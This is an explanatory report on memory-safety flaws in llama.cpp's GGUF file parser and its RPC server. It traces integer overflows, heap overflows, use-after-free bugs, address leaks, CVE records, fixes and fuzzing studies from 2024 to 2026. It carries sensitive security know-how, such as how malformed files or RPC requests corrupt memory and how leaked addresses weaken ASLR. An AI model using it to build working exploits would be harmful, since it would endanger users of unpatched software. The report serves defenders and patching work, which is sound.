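# Security vulnerabilities in GGUF file parsing and the llama.cpp RPC server

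## What are GGUF files and the RPC server, and how can bad input corrupt memory?

llama.cpp is an open-source C/C++ program and library for running language models on local hardware, which may be a laptop, a workstation or a company's own server. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023, when its stated goal was to run a model on a MacBook, as Willison recalls in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (2026). Beneath it lies ggml, a library for computing with tensors, the multi-dimensional arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights. ggml also contains a parser for GGUF, the file format in which people share models for llama.cpp, and an optional RPC (remote procedure call) server, which lets one machine run computations for another.

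Since January 2024, security researchers have reported memory-safety flaws in both the GGUF parser and the RPC server. These flaws let a program read or write memory outside the area meant for the data, or memory it has already released. The software's reach has since grown, and *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (Bevenius, 2026) describes hardware ranging from consumer machines to high-end enterprise servers.

### Why people download model files from strangers

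Much of the reason is size. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Cutting the precision like this is called quantization, and it lets a large model fit on an ordinary computer. The companies that train open models typically publish the full-precision weights, and volunteers quantize them, pack them into GGUF files and upload the results.

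Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, as of April 2026. GGUF made up about 89.5% of the quantized models there. Users often take a high download count as a sign that a file is safe, but it shows only that many people have downloaded it. llama.cpp's maintainers have changed their documentation and examples to point to "known-good quantizations" from the project rather than to outside uploaders, according to the release note (NewReleases, *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8468*).

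### What a GGUF file contains

A GGUF file is meant to hold everything a program needs to load a model. ggml's specification fixes the order of the file's parts.

The file starts with a header. The first four bytes spell "GGUF", a marker called magic bytes, and the next four give the format version, currently 3. The next two 8-byte numbers give the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries in the file.

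The metadata entries follow directly. Each consists of a key, such as `general.architecture`, a code for the value's type, and the value itself, which may be a number, a true-or-false flag, a string of text or an array. A string starts with an 8-byte length and has no end marker, so only that length shows where the text stops. An array starts with a code for its element type and an 8-byte element count, and its elements may themselves be arrays. The metadata also holds the chat template, a small script that formats a conversation before the model reads it. Because entries vary in size and sit back to back, a parser has to read them in order, and a single wrong length makes it misread everything after it.

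The tensor descriptions come next. Each contains the tensor's name, the number of dimensions (at most four), the size of each dimension, a code for the numeric type, and an offset, which is the distance from the start of the data area to the tensor's weights. The tensor data follows after some padding and makes up nearly all of a typical file.

The specification limits several of these fields. For example, a tensor's name may have at most 64 bytes, and a metadata key at most 65,535. But an attacker can put any number in any field, so only the parser can enforce these limits.

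This matters because the parser has to set aside memory before it reads most of the content, and it works out how much from numbers in the file. Archibald, in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, went through these calculations for the data company Databricks in January 2024. In the code of that time they worked as follows:

| Number in the file | Memory that the parser requested |
|---|---|
| Metadata count | count × size of one metadata record |
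| String length | length + 1 byte |
| Array element count | count × size of one element |
| Tensor count | count × size of one tensor description |

The parser also used an array's type code to look up the size of one element in a table. If the code was beyond the end of the table, the parser read whatever was in memory there and treated it as the size. A tensor's dimensions and type determine how many bytes its weights should occupy.

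### How a wrong number becomes a bad write

The amount of memory a C program needs often isn't known in advance, so the program requests blocks of memory while it runs, from a pool called the heap. Each request gives a number of bytes, and the allocator, the code that manages the heap, returns the address of the first one. The program uses that address to access the block, but C does not check that each access falls inside it. Accessing the eleventh item of a ten-item list causes an error in Python, but a C program computes where that item would be and reads or writes whatever is there. C++ has containers that keep track of their size, but it also permits C's style of memory access, and low-level code such as ggml uses it a lot.

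Three kinds of mistake follow from this. In an out-of-bounds read, the program reads bytes that belong to something else and may pass them on. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* describes a case in another part of llama.cpp, where a malformed file of saved session state made the program read past the end of an array and copy pieces of the heap into the server's log. An out-of-bounds write changes data that belongs to something else, and it is called a heap overflow when it runs past the end of a heap block. In a use after free, the program gives a block back but keeps the address and uses it again later, when the allocator may have given the same bytes to another part of the program. For example, one part may then treat as text what the other has stored as an address.

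A heap overflow in a parser often starts with arithmetic. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a result that is too large wraps around past zero, like a car's odometer. With 8 bits, the largest number is 255. Suppose a file lists 26 items of 10 bytes each. The program needs 260 bytes, but in 8 bits the result is 260 − 256 = 4, so it requests only 4 bytes. The loop that fills the block still runs 26 times, because the count itself is unchanged, and it writes 256 bytes past the end.

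GGUF counts have 64 bits, so the wraparound happens only at about 18 quintillion. No real model comes near that, which may be why such a check is easy to leave out. But an attacker does not need a file of that size, because the count is just eight bytes in the header, and whoever writes the file can set them to any value.

The program can prevent the overflow by checking the count before multiplying. In the 8-bit example, it divides 255 by 10, gets 25, and rejects any count above 25. A parser can also compare each count and length with the number of bytes left in the file, since a file with 1,000 bytes left cannot hold a 5,000-byte string. Each check takes a line or two of code, but it is hard to put them everywhere a number from outside the program enters a size calculation, and to keep them there as the code changes.

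### Crashes, code execution and leaked addresses

A crash is the simpler outcome of a bad write. If the program tries to access an address that the operating system has not assigned to it, the system stops it. The write may also damage the allocator's records, as in Archibald's demonstration, where the program aborted after a failed consistency check. Other bad input stops the program before any write happens. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* concerns a malformed tensor description that makes the RPC server fail an assertion, a test that halts a program when a value is impossible. An attacker can use this to crash the server, but a failed assertion does not by itself give control of the machine.

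Memory corruption can lead to code execution when the overwritten bytes control what the program does next. Heap blocks often hold the addresses of data or of functions the program will call. If an attacker can replace one of these addresses, the program will later write to or jump to a location the attacker chose. Archibald judged several of the GGUF overflows well suited to this because the attacker controlled how far the write ran and much of the data written into the neighbouring memory.

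The attacker still has to know which address to put there. Modern operating systems make that hard with address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places a program's code, libraries and heap at different addresses each time it starts. A guess is therefore far more likely to crash the program than to take it over. But the system moves each library as one piece, so the distances inside it stay the same, and one leaked address can reveal where everything else in that library is. This is why researchers take leaks seriously even when the leaked bytes contain nothing private. Rohlf (2025), in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*, found that the server routinely sent clients raw memory addresses as labels for the blocks it had set aside for them.

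### What the RPC server is for

The RPC server lets several machines jointly run a model that is too large for any one of them. Each helper machine runs a program named `rpc-server`, which makes its graphics cards or processor available over the network. The main machine sends it tensors and the operations to perform on them. By default, llama.cpp spreads the weights across all local and remote devices in proportion to the memory each one has.

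Most users never run the RPC server, which has to be enabled with a build option when llama.cpp is compiled and then started as a separate program. By default it listens on port 50052 at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to reach itself, so no other machine can connect. According to its README, the server is a proof of concept, "fragile and insecure", and should never be run on an open network or in a sensitive environment.

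The default address lets only the server's own machine connect, so anyone who wants to share work between machines has to change it or route the traffic through a tunnel. The default therefore protects people less than it might seem to. *Configure the worker nodes*, a tutorial from the chip designer Arm, has readers start each worker so that it accepts connections on all of its network interfaces. It also tells them to keep the server off the internet and admit only trusted addresses, which leaves the firewall as the main protection.

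The RPC server has no authentication, meaning it doesn't require a password, key or other proof of identity, so anyone who can connect can send it commands. Rohlf also noted that it lacks a sandbox, an isolated environment that would limit what a compromised server could reach. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reported at the end of November 2026 that authentication was still missing. The messages sent to the server carry their own lengths and tensor descriptions, much as a GGUF file does, so the server is open to the same kinds of mistake as the parser.

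### Two attackers in different positions

An attacker who uses a GGUF file needs a victim to open it. The attacker uploads the file to a public site, perhaps as a quantization of a popular model. The attack can work even if the victim's firewall blocks all incoming connections, because the victim downloads the file. But the attacker has to choose the file's contents in advance, usually without knowing the victim's operating system, llama.cpp build or memory layout. Address randomisation is a significant obstacle because the file cannot change in response to a leaked memory address.

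An attacker can target the RPC server without the victim doing anything beyond leaving it running. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists the requirement for one such attack as "just TCP access to the RPC server port". The attacker can also send a request, read an address in the reply, and use it in the next request. The entry describes the combination of a bad write and leaked addresses as enough to defeat ASLR and run code remotely. But far fewer people are exposed, because the attack only works on machines running the server. According to Faisal, these machines often sit on internal networks broader than their operators realise, so an intruder who has broken into any computer there may be able to reach the port.

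In either case, the attacker's code starts with the permissions of the program it has taken over. On a personal computer, those permissions can include access to all of the user's documents and saved credentials.

### How to read the vulnerability records

A CVE identifier, such as CVE-2026-34159, is a public label for one reported vulnerability, with a year and a serial number. Researchers, maintainers and Linux distributions use it to be sure they mean the same bug. A vulnerability can have a CVE identifier without having a fix. For example, the Linux distribution Debian, which packages llama.cpp, lists CVE-2026-86317 as unfixed.

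Many records also carry a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The score reflects the difference between the two attackers because it depends partly on whether an attack works over a network, whether it needs a login, and whether a user must act, for example by opening a file. Scores for the same flaw can differ because several versions of the scale are in use. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) lists one RPC server flaw at 6.9, 7.3 and 7.5 under three versions, which makes it "medium" on the newest and "high" on the previous version.

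A high score also doesn't mean that anyone has exploited the flaw. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) scores a different RPC server flaw 9.3 but reports that public databases contain no exploit for it. That flaw is also not in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

A user needs the build number of a copy of llama.cpp to tell whether it is affected. The project labels its releases b8491, b8492 and so on, and a vulnerability record typically gives the first build that contains the fix, which is b8492 for CVE-2026-34159. Faisal dates b12604 to 21 November 2026 and b12658 to 24 November, so a copy that is a few weeks old can be hundreds of builds behind.

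Since 2026, llama.cpp has had version numbers as well as build numbers. Debian's *News for package llama.cpp* shows the package's label changing from 10438 to 0.2.0 within a week in August, and some CVE records now give a version where older ones gave a build. Version 1.0.0 followed in November. The version numbers mainly show developers when an update may break programs that depend on the library, as Daws explains in *Llama.cpp promises stable API with major version rules* (2026). Security fixes are still identified by build number, so a user whose copy shows only a version has to look up which build it came from.

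## How could opening a GGUF file corrupt memory, and did the fixes hold?

In January 2024 the GGUF parser used nearly every count and length in a file without checking it. Archibald reported these flaws to the project on 23 January, and the maintainers merged patches on 29 January. The parser still had checks like the ones the patches added in May 2026. But from June 2025 onwards, researchers found at least five more memory-safety flaws that a GGUF file could trigger, in calculations that the 2024 patches did not cover.

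### Counts that wrap around

Archibald described six flaws, five of which have CVE identifiers (CVE-2024-25664 to CVE-2024-25668). In each of these five, the parser calculated how much memory to request from a number in the file without checking that the result fit in 64 bits. The sixth is the unchecked array type code, which could give the parser a nonsensical element size and make the size calculation overflow.

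The metadata count (CVE-2024-25664) shows the arithmetic. Archibald's test file declares 384,307,168,202,282,330 metadata entries, and each entry takes 48 bytes in memory:

384,307,168,202,282,330 × 48 = 2⁶⁴ + 224

A 64-bit number cannot hold 2⁶⁴, so only the 224 remains, and the parser requests 224 bytes, enough for four entries. The loop that stores the entries still uses the original count, so it writes the fifth entry across the end of the block and continues past it. The test file holds only 1,280 entries, and the loop stops with a read error when they run out. By then the parser has written about 61,000 bytes into and beyond the 224-byte block.

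To prevent this, the parser only has to reject any count above 384,307,168,202,282,325, which is the largest 64-bit number divided by 48, rounded down. The count in the test file exceeds that limit by five.

In the string bug (CVE-2024-25665), the overflow came from an addition rather than a multiplication. The parser requested one byte more than the string's length. If the file gave that length as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, adding 1 produced 0. The allocator then returned its smallest block, and the parser copied text into it using the original length. To prevent this, the parser has to rule out the largest value before adding 1. Rejecting any string longer than the rest of the file is better, because it also catches lengths that are impossibly large but don't overflow.

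Archibald's findings reached a wider audience on 26 March 2024, when Simon Willison linked to them on his blog. He urged people to upgrade llama.cpp if their copy was more than a month old, and to do the same for llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use the library.

### One bug, two CVE numbers

Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, found several of the same flaws at the same time. Francesco Benvenuto tested commit 18c2e17 of llama.cpp (a commit is a saved state of the source code). Talos contacted the project on 29 January, the day the patches appeared, but received no reply. It confirmed that the patches worked and published its reports on 26 February.

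Talos scored each flaw 8.8 and backed each report with a crash log from AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks a program's memory accesses and stops the program at the first bad one. In Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library gguf_fread_str heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024), for example, the log records a 23-byte write into a one-byte block. These logs prove that a file could corrupt memory. Talos and Archibald both considered it possible that an attacker could also run their own code, but neither demonstrated it.

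Both groups obtained their own CVE identifiers, so counting identifiers overstates the number of bugs. Talos's string-length bug, CVE-2024-23496, is the same as CVE-2024-25665, and its bug in arrays of strings, CVE-2024-21825, is the same as CVE-2024-25668. Talos's *llama.cpp GGUF library header.n_tensors heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) describes the unchecked tensor count that Archibald reported as CVE-2024-25666.

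One of Talos's findings does not appear in Archibald's post, and it involves no wraparound at all. Talos' *llama.cpp GGUF library info->ne heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024) describes how the parser stored a tensor's dimensions in a list with four places. The file states how many dimensions follow, and the parser accepted any 32-bit number there. With a fifth dimension it wrote past the end of the list, and with enough of them past the end of the whole block. The two disclosures therefore cover seven distinct flaws:

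| Number in the file | CVE | Check that repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata count | CVE-2024-25664 | At most the largest 64-bit number ÷ 48 |
| Tensor count | CVE-2024-25666 | At most the largest 64-bit number ÷ 88 |
| String length | CVE-2024-25665, CVE-2024-23496 | Below the largest 64-bit number, and no longer than the rest of the file |
| Array element count | CVE-2024-25667 | At most the largest 64-bit number ÷ element size |
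| Element count, arrays of strings | CVE-2024-25668, CVE-2024-21825 | At most the largest 64-bit number ÷ 16 |
| Array type code | none | Within the table of element sizes |
| Number of dimensions | CVE-2024-21802 | At most 4 |

### A length that turned negative

The next flaw was in the code that handles the model's vocabulary, outside the parser. The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a GGUF file stores each token's text as a string. Before llama.cpp copies that text into a buffer, it compares the text's length with the space available. This check failed because of how the program stored the two numbers.

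llama.cpp (2025) explains the failure in the project's own advisory for CVE-2025-49847, which Gerganov published on 14 June 2025. The token's length was a 64-bit number that cannot be negative. The size of the buffer was a 32-bit number that can be, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. To compare them, the program converted the length to the 32-bit kind. A length of 2,147,483,648 then became −2,147,483,648, which is less than any buffer size, so the program concluded that the text would fit. The copy itself used the true length and wrote about two gigabytes into a far smaller space.

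The fix, in b5662, reverses the conversion by changing the buffer size to the larger type before comparing the two. Salvatore reported the flaw to Debian's packagers in *Bug#1108113* as "grave", the distribution's second-highest severity.

Exploiting this flaw takes a larger file than exploiting those of 2024. A false count takes up only eight bytes, but here the file must contain the oversized text itself, which makes it larger than two gigabytes. That size would not look suspicious, since many real models are bigger.

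### Three calculations behind one block of memory

The first of three related flaws appeared a month later. All three concern how the parser calculates the memory needed for tensor data. It computes the number of bytes in each tensor, adds these up, and uses the total to decide how much memory to request. Any of these steps can wrap around, and over eight months each received its own CVE.

| Calculation | CVE | Published | First fixed build |
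|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in one tensor | CVE-2026-33298 | March 2026 | b7824 |
| Total for all tensors | CVE-2025-53630 | July 2025 | b5854 |
| Size of the memory request | CVE-2026-27940 | March 2026 | b8146 |

Researchers first found a problem in how the parser totalled tensor sizes. *Root Cause Analysis of CVE-2025-53630*, by t1b4n3, explains that the parser added each tensor's size to a 64-bit total without checking whether the total had passed 2⁶⁴. A few tensors with enormous declared sizes could therefore make the total wrap around to a small number, and the parser would request a small block of memory. It then gave each tensor an address by adding the tensor's offset, also taken from the file, to the start of the block. A tensor with a large offset ended up with an address far outside the block.

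The parser compared each tensor's offset with the running total, which catches gaps and overlaps between tensors. But a large offset can match the total just before the total wraps around, and the parser did not compare the offsets with the size of the memory block it finally received.

This flaw only takes effect when a program uses the parser to load the weights together with their descriptions, a limit that the severity score does not reflect. The demonstration that t1b4n3 analysed produced an out-of-bounds read in an example program that prints the first values of each tensor, and t1b4n3 was still working on a fuller exploit. NVD's *CVE-2025-53630 Detail* (2025) gives a severity score of 8.9 and identifies the commit with the fix. Mend.io's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) lists b5854 as the first build that contains it.

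The fix did not cover the next calculation in the same function. A total just below 2⁶⁴ is a valid 64-bit number, but it can wrap around when the program adds to it. OSV's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) places the new flaw in `mem_size`, the size of the memory request. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), the program then wrote at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of the block. The NVD entry calls this a bypass of CVE-2025-53630, whose fix "overlooked some areas". In MITRE's *CVE-2026-27940*, an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists a proof of concept and no active exploitation.

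CVE-2026-33298 comes before the total, in the function `ggml_nbytes`, which computes the size of one tensor. The function starts with the size of a single element and adds an amount for each dimension. llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) works through a tensor of 4-byte numbers whose third dimension is slightly more than 2⁴². Each step along that dimension covers 2²² bytes, so it should add

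2⁴² × 2²² = 2⁶⁴ bytes,

which wraps around to zero. Only the two small dimensions still count, and the function returns about 4 megabytes for a tensor that would really occupy about 18 exabytes, or 18 billion gigabytes.

The parser had a check here too, but it limited the number of elements rather than bytes. The tensor has about 2⁶² elements, below the limit of 2⁶³, but at four bytes per element its size exceeds 2⁶⁴ bytes.

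This is also why a check on the total could not have been enough. The total adds up whatever `ggml_nbytes` returns, and 4 megabytes is an ordinary size for a tensor, so the later check cannot detect the error. The advisory proposes using checked arithmetic, which reports when a result does not fit, in the size function itself, and having the parser verify the size in bytes before it accepts a tensor.

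A copy needs build b8146 or newer to have all three fixes. The fix for `ggml_nbytes` arrived in b7824, more than 300 builds before the fix for the memory request, although the project published its `ggml_nbytes` advisory six days after the CVE for the memory request. That advisory lists only builds before b7437 as affected, while MITRE's *CVE-2026-33298* lists every build before b7824. The later number is safer to rely on.

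Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27272* (2026) lists CVE-2026-33298 at 7.8, and CVE-2026-27940 has the same score, a full point below the 8.8 that Talos gave in 2024. The lower scores don't show progress, because the possible damage is the same. The underlying ratings differ only in that Talos treated a downloaded file as a network attack, whereas in the 2026 scores it is rated as a local attack.

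### Six alleged flaws without CVEs

On 15 May 2026, a message to oss-security, a public mailing list for flaws in open-source software, alleged six more problems in the parser. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), the text attached to that message, credits the findings to Hermes Agent, an AI agent from the company Nous Research that audited the code automatically. Its timeline lists only discovery and publication, both on 15 May, and mentions no prior contact with the maintainers.

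The most serious claim, with a self-assigned score of 9.1, concerns alignment. The metadata specifies an alignment value, and the parser finds the tensor data by rounding its position in the file up to the next multiple of that value. It accepts any power of two, however large. The advisory describes an integer overflow on 32-bit systems and an incorrect result on 64-bit ones. The 32-bit overflow is plausible, but the 64-bit claim appears to be a mistake, because the quoted formula gives the right answer in 64-bit arithmetic. With a huge alignment, the parser moves far beyond the end of the file, where a read returns no data. That should make loading fail, but it does not by itself corrupt memory.

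The demonstration file for this claim also has an error. It gives the length of the key `general.alignment` as 16 bytes, but the key has 17. A parser would read the last letter as part of the next field and find an unknown type, so the file would probably fail before the alignment value had any effect. This suggests that nobody had tested the file.

The other five claims are weaker still as evidence of memory corruption:

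- The parser allows strings of up to 1 gigabyte and arrays of up to about a billion elements, which could exhaust memory. The advisory concedes that checks against the remaining file size limit this.
- A separate Python reader has no limit on the number of dimensions. This affects conversion and inspection tools, and the alleged result is again exhausted memory.
- A conversion between number types could go wrong with extreme values, mainly on 32-bit systems.
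- The parser reads a type code without checking its range, although a later step rejects unknown types. The advisory maintains that array types can slip past this step, but includes no file that does so.
- A block size of zero could cause a division by zero. The code already tests for zero, as the advisory acknowledges.

Openwall's archive shows no reply to the message. Six months later, Debian's tracking page for *llama.cpp* listed no open flaw that clearly matched any of the six. The closest was CVE-2026-52131, a failed assertion in the parser's reading code that would stop the program in b5693 and earlier builds. It may or may not be related to the type-code claim.

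The code quoted in the advisory shows that by May 2026 the parser checked the metadata and tensor counts against the largest safe value, rejected tensors with more than four dimensions, and checked lengths against what was left of the file. These were the fixes needed for the 2024 flaws, and they remained after the parser moved to a new C++ source file. The 1-gigabyte limit on strings would now also stop the oversized token behind CVE-2025-49847 before it reached the vocabulary code.

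### What a day of fuzzing found

In September 2026, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama published a more systematic test in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, a study of whether prompts stay confidential when a model runs locally. They first tested llama.cpp commit 388d39f3e in two ways to see whether a malicious GGUF file could compromise it before any prompt arrived.

First, they made malformed files by hand: 80 to test the parser's checks on memory requests, and 21 with faulty headers, such as impossible dimensions or metadata lengths. The parser rejected every one. They then ran AFL++ for 24 hours. This fuzzing tool changes valid inputs at random, runs the program on each result and keeps the variants that reach new parts of the code. It ran the parser more than 12 million times, while AddressSanitizer checked for bad memory accesses and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checked for operations whose behavior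 C leaves undefined. Neither reported anything, and no malformed file loaded as a model.

This is good evidence that the simple mistakes of 2024 are gone. A parser that multiplied an unchecked metadata count would probably fail such a test quickly, because fuzzers routinely try extreme values in single fields. The result is much weaker evidence against flaws like CVE-2026-33298. Triggering that flaw requires several dimensions whose product lands just past 2⁶⁴ in an otherwise consistent file, and random changes rarely produce such a combination. The tools could also miss the wraparound. C defines what happens when an unsigned number wraps, so UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer does not normally report it, and AddressSanitizer reports an error only if the program then touches memory outside the block.

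Zero failures in 12 million runs also does not mean that an attack is unlikely, since an attacker picks one input deliberately. Ibrahim and colleagues limit the finding to the files, configuration and software version they tested, and write that undiscovered flaws may exist elsewhere.

The software version matters because llama.cpp changes quickly. According to Debian, build b11003 introduced a flaw, CVE-2026-133710, in the code that loads the `hrm_text` model architecture. The loader calculates the number of layers from several metadata values, and the result can wrap around at 2³², about 4.3 billion. The false layer count then passes the check meant to limit it, and the loader writes past the end of its list of layers. Build numbers had reached 10438 in mid-August, so the September study probably tested code without this flaw. Fuzzing the parser might not have exposed it anyway, because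 the loader runs after the parser has accepted the file. The maintainers fixed the flaw in b12556, but Debian's testing release still contained the vulnerable code at the end of November.

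## Why has the RPC server needed repeated repairs?

The RPC server's most serious flaws arise because clients send the memory addresses that the server should read or write. The server has to check each address before using it, but its checks have not been consistent across commands. Since August 2024 the maintainers have added checks to one command after another, and researchers have kept finding ways around them.

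Radoslav Gerganov wrote the RPC server (Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp itself). The project added it on 14 May 2024 through pull request 6829. *ggml : add RPC backend* (Radoslav Gerganov, 2024) describes a component that sends every operation to a remote machine, where ggml's ordinary CPU and GPU code runs it.

### What a client sends

According to Rohlf's July 2025 review of the server, a request consists of one byte for the command, eight bytes for the size of the body, and the body itself. A reply has only a size and data. The first request on a connection is a greeting, which the server answers with its protocol version. The client can then ask the server to set aside a block of memory, called a buffer, copy tensors into and out of it, and run calculations on them.

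For commands with a fixed-length body, the server checks the stated size against that length. For other commands, it accepts the stated size and allocates that many bytes before reading the body.

Most bodies contain only a few whole numbers. The exception is the tensor record, which the code calls `rpc_tensor`. Its main fields are:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `type` | Code for the numeric type |
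| `ne` | Size of each dimension |
| `op`, `op_params` | Operation that produces the tensor, and its settings |
| `buffer` | Server buffer that holds the tensor |
| `data` | Memory address where the tensor's values start |
| `view_src` | Another tensor whose memory this one shares |

The `buffer` and `data` fields hold addresses in the server's memory. The server gives the client these addresses when it sets up a buffer, and the client sends them back in later requests. A malicious client can send any other 64-bit number instead.

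The RPC server is easier to attack than the GGUF parser because its clients supply memory addresses directly. If the server doesn't check an address, an attacker can write values wherever they choose with an ordinary store request. A GGUF file gives a tensor's position as an offset, and the parser works out the address, so an attacker has to make the parser miscalculate before anything ends up in the wrong place.

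The server has to check the whole range of memory that a request covers, not just its start. Suppose a buffer runs from address 1,000 to 2,000 and a client wants to write 100 bytes at 1,950. The write would start inside the buffer but end at 2,050. The server can subtract 1,950 from 2,000 to get the space remaining, and refuse the write because it is larger than 50 bytes. Subtracting is safer than adding the size to the address, because with a very large size the sum could wrap around to a small number and pass the check.

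### The first three repairs

In August 2024, three months after the server's release, the project fixed three flaws with build b3561. In each, the server used a field of the tensor record without checking it.

OSV's *CVE-2024-42477* (2024) describes a flaw in how the server handled the `type` field. The server used the type code to look up a size in a table without checking the code first. Archibald had reported the same mistake in the GGUF parser seven months earlier. The flaw could leak some memory contents and has a severity score of 5.3.

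The other two flaws involve the `data` address and are much more serious. CVE-2024-42478 let a client read from any address. GCVE's *CVE-2024-42478* places the flaw in `get_tensor`, the code that sends a tensor's values to the client. Intruder's *CVE-2024-42478* lists a score of 9.8, which is for a flaw that also lets an attacker change data and disrupt the server, although the description mentions only reading.

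CVE-2024-42479 let a client write to any address. GitHub, which hosts llama.cpp's code, scored it 10.0 for severity, the figure listed in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.8, which is also the figure in *CVE-2024-42479* (2024) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The scores differ only on whether an attack could directly affect anything beyond the vulnerable program.

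The `type` field caused trouble again in April 2025. llama.cpp's *Misc. bug*, a report in the project's issue tracker, describes how an invalid type code shut down the server. The code checked the type by then, but it used an assertion, so one bad request stopped the whole program. The reporter wanted the server to log an error, reject the request and keep running. The maintainers have made that kind of change to at least one of the address checks.

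### The command that the 2024 repairs missed

The 2024 fixes added address checks to the commands that read and write a tensor. Another command, `GRAPH_COMPUTE`, runs a whole calculation on the server. Its body contains a graph, which lists tensor records and the operations that connect them, such as matrix multiplication.

All three commands use the function `deserialize_tensor` to turn a tensor record into a ggml tensor. This function compared the `data` address with the buffer's limits, but if the record's `buffer` field was zero, it had no limits to compare with, so it skipped the check and kept the address. The read and write commands had the extra checks from 2024, but the graph command did not, so its operations used whatever address the client had sent.

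This is CVE-2026-34159. A client could use it to both read and write arbitrary memory, whereas each of the two 2024 address flaws allowed only one of these. In February 2026, the reporter used it to run code of their choosing on a test server. Remote code execution had been only a possibility for the GGUF flaws of 2024. The gap had existed for almost two years, since the server's first version.

The fix in b8492 makes the graph code reject any tensor that has no buffer. NVD then published *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* (2026) on 1 April. But the new check also rejected legitimate graphs, because a graph can include tensors in the client's own memory, which have no buffer on the server. Users began to see the error "invalid tensor: null buffer".

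Radoslav Gerganov, posting as rgerganov (2026), merged a fix on 27 March. It required changes on both machines. One user who had apparently updated only the server got a different error, then confirmed that the fix worked. A stricter rule in the shared function would not have been a simple solution, because some records without a buffer were valid and the code had to distinguish them from malicious ones.

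### What a fuzzer and a code review found in 2025

Rohlf had examined the server eight months before that repair. llama.cpp already had fuzzers in OSS-Fuzz, a project that continuously tests open-source software, but none covered the RPC server.

Network servers can be awkward to fuzz because they expect input from another program. Rohlf noticed that the RPC server's main loop accepts any open connection, so the fuzzer could create a local connection, keep one end and pass the other directly to the loop. For each test, it sent a valid greeting followed by generated data, then closed its end to make the loop stop. Everything ran in one process, so the fuzzing tool libFuzzer could track which code each input reached. Rohlf ran the tests on the processor because running them on the Mac's graphics hardware made the machine freeze and restart several times.

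The fuzzer quickly found two kinds of failure. In the first, a client sent commands out of order and referred to a buffer that did not exist. Four commands then tried to use a null pointer, an address of zero that points to nothing, and the server crashed. Rohlf thought an attacker could use these crashes only to stop the server. Rohlf submitted the missing checks under the username struct (2025, in *GGML*), and a maintainer approved them on 25 July 2025 and merged them.

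The second kind came from the stated size of a message. A size near or above 2.1 billion bytes was likely to make the server's memory allocation fail. A fixed upper limit would let the fuzzer reach deeper code, but Rohlf doubted it would suit production use.

These crashes also kept the fuzzer from getting far, so the test provides little evidence about the code that runs complex graphs. Rohlf found a more important problem by reading the source. The server uses raw addresses as buffer labels, which weakens address randomisation. Rohlf used OpenAI's o4-mini model to speed up the analysis, but it did not detect the address leak.

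Rohlf proposed giving each buffer a random 64-bit number instead. The server would keep a table matching these numbers to buffers, so a client could refer to a buffer without knowing its address. This change was apparently not in the code in February 2026, when the reporter of CVE-2026-34159 found that the server still used raw addresses. It also would not have removed every leak, since Rohlf listed others in the handling of the `data` and `view_src` fields. According to ThreatRoundup, in November 2026 clients could still learn a buffer's starting address.

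Rohlf judged the message-handling code "mostly sane" and considered the design weaker because it lacked authentication and a sandbox. Rohlf also expected further flaws to lie deeper than the message handling. Later findings largely support this, since they concern what the server does with tensors and graphs after it has read a message, although the mistakes were still in the RPC server's own code. A 2026 audit by the security company Cyera focused on three areas that did not include the RPC server, according to Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*.

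### Five more flaws in 2026

Five further RPC flaws received CVE identifiers between August and November 2026:

| CVE | What went wrong | Possible result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-39909 | A stored graph used buffers that no longer existed | Code execution | b8585 |
| CVE-2026-78147 | No check on the operation or its settings | Unclear | None listed |
| CVE-2026-78148 | Graph code used a null pointer | Crash | Proposed, but not merged by late August |
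| CVE-2026-86317 | No check on the tensor's dimensions | Crash | None listed |
| CVE-2026-137567 | No address check for an empty tensor | Code execution | b12658 |

Checking a graph's memory addresses once is not always enough. The server can store a graph so that the client can run it again without resending it. According to VulnCheck's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026), a client could store a graph, release the buffers it used, and then run it again, when the same memory might hold something else. Even if the addresses were valid when the graph arrived, the server also has to check whether they are still valid when it runs the graph again.

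VulnCheck, a security company that issues CVE identifiers, scores this flaw 9.2 on the newest version of the scale and 8.1 on the previous one. The 8.1 would be 9.8 if VulnCheck had not rated the attack as complex.

The next three vulnerabilities are narrower. NVD's *CVE-2026-78147 Detail* (2026) points out that the b8492 fix rejects missing buffers but does not check which operation a tensor record requests. The entry does not explain what an attacker could do with this, and its score is based on limited damage. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78148* (2026) describes a crash in the graph code, and Lutra Security's *ggml-org llama.cpp RPC Server ggml-rpc.cpp deserialize_tensor assertion* (2026) describes a failed assertion.

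The project's issue tracker automatically closed the reports for CVE-2026-78147 and CVE-2026-86317 because of inactivity, so their closure does not mean that the maintainers had fixed the problems or found the reports wrong.

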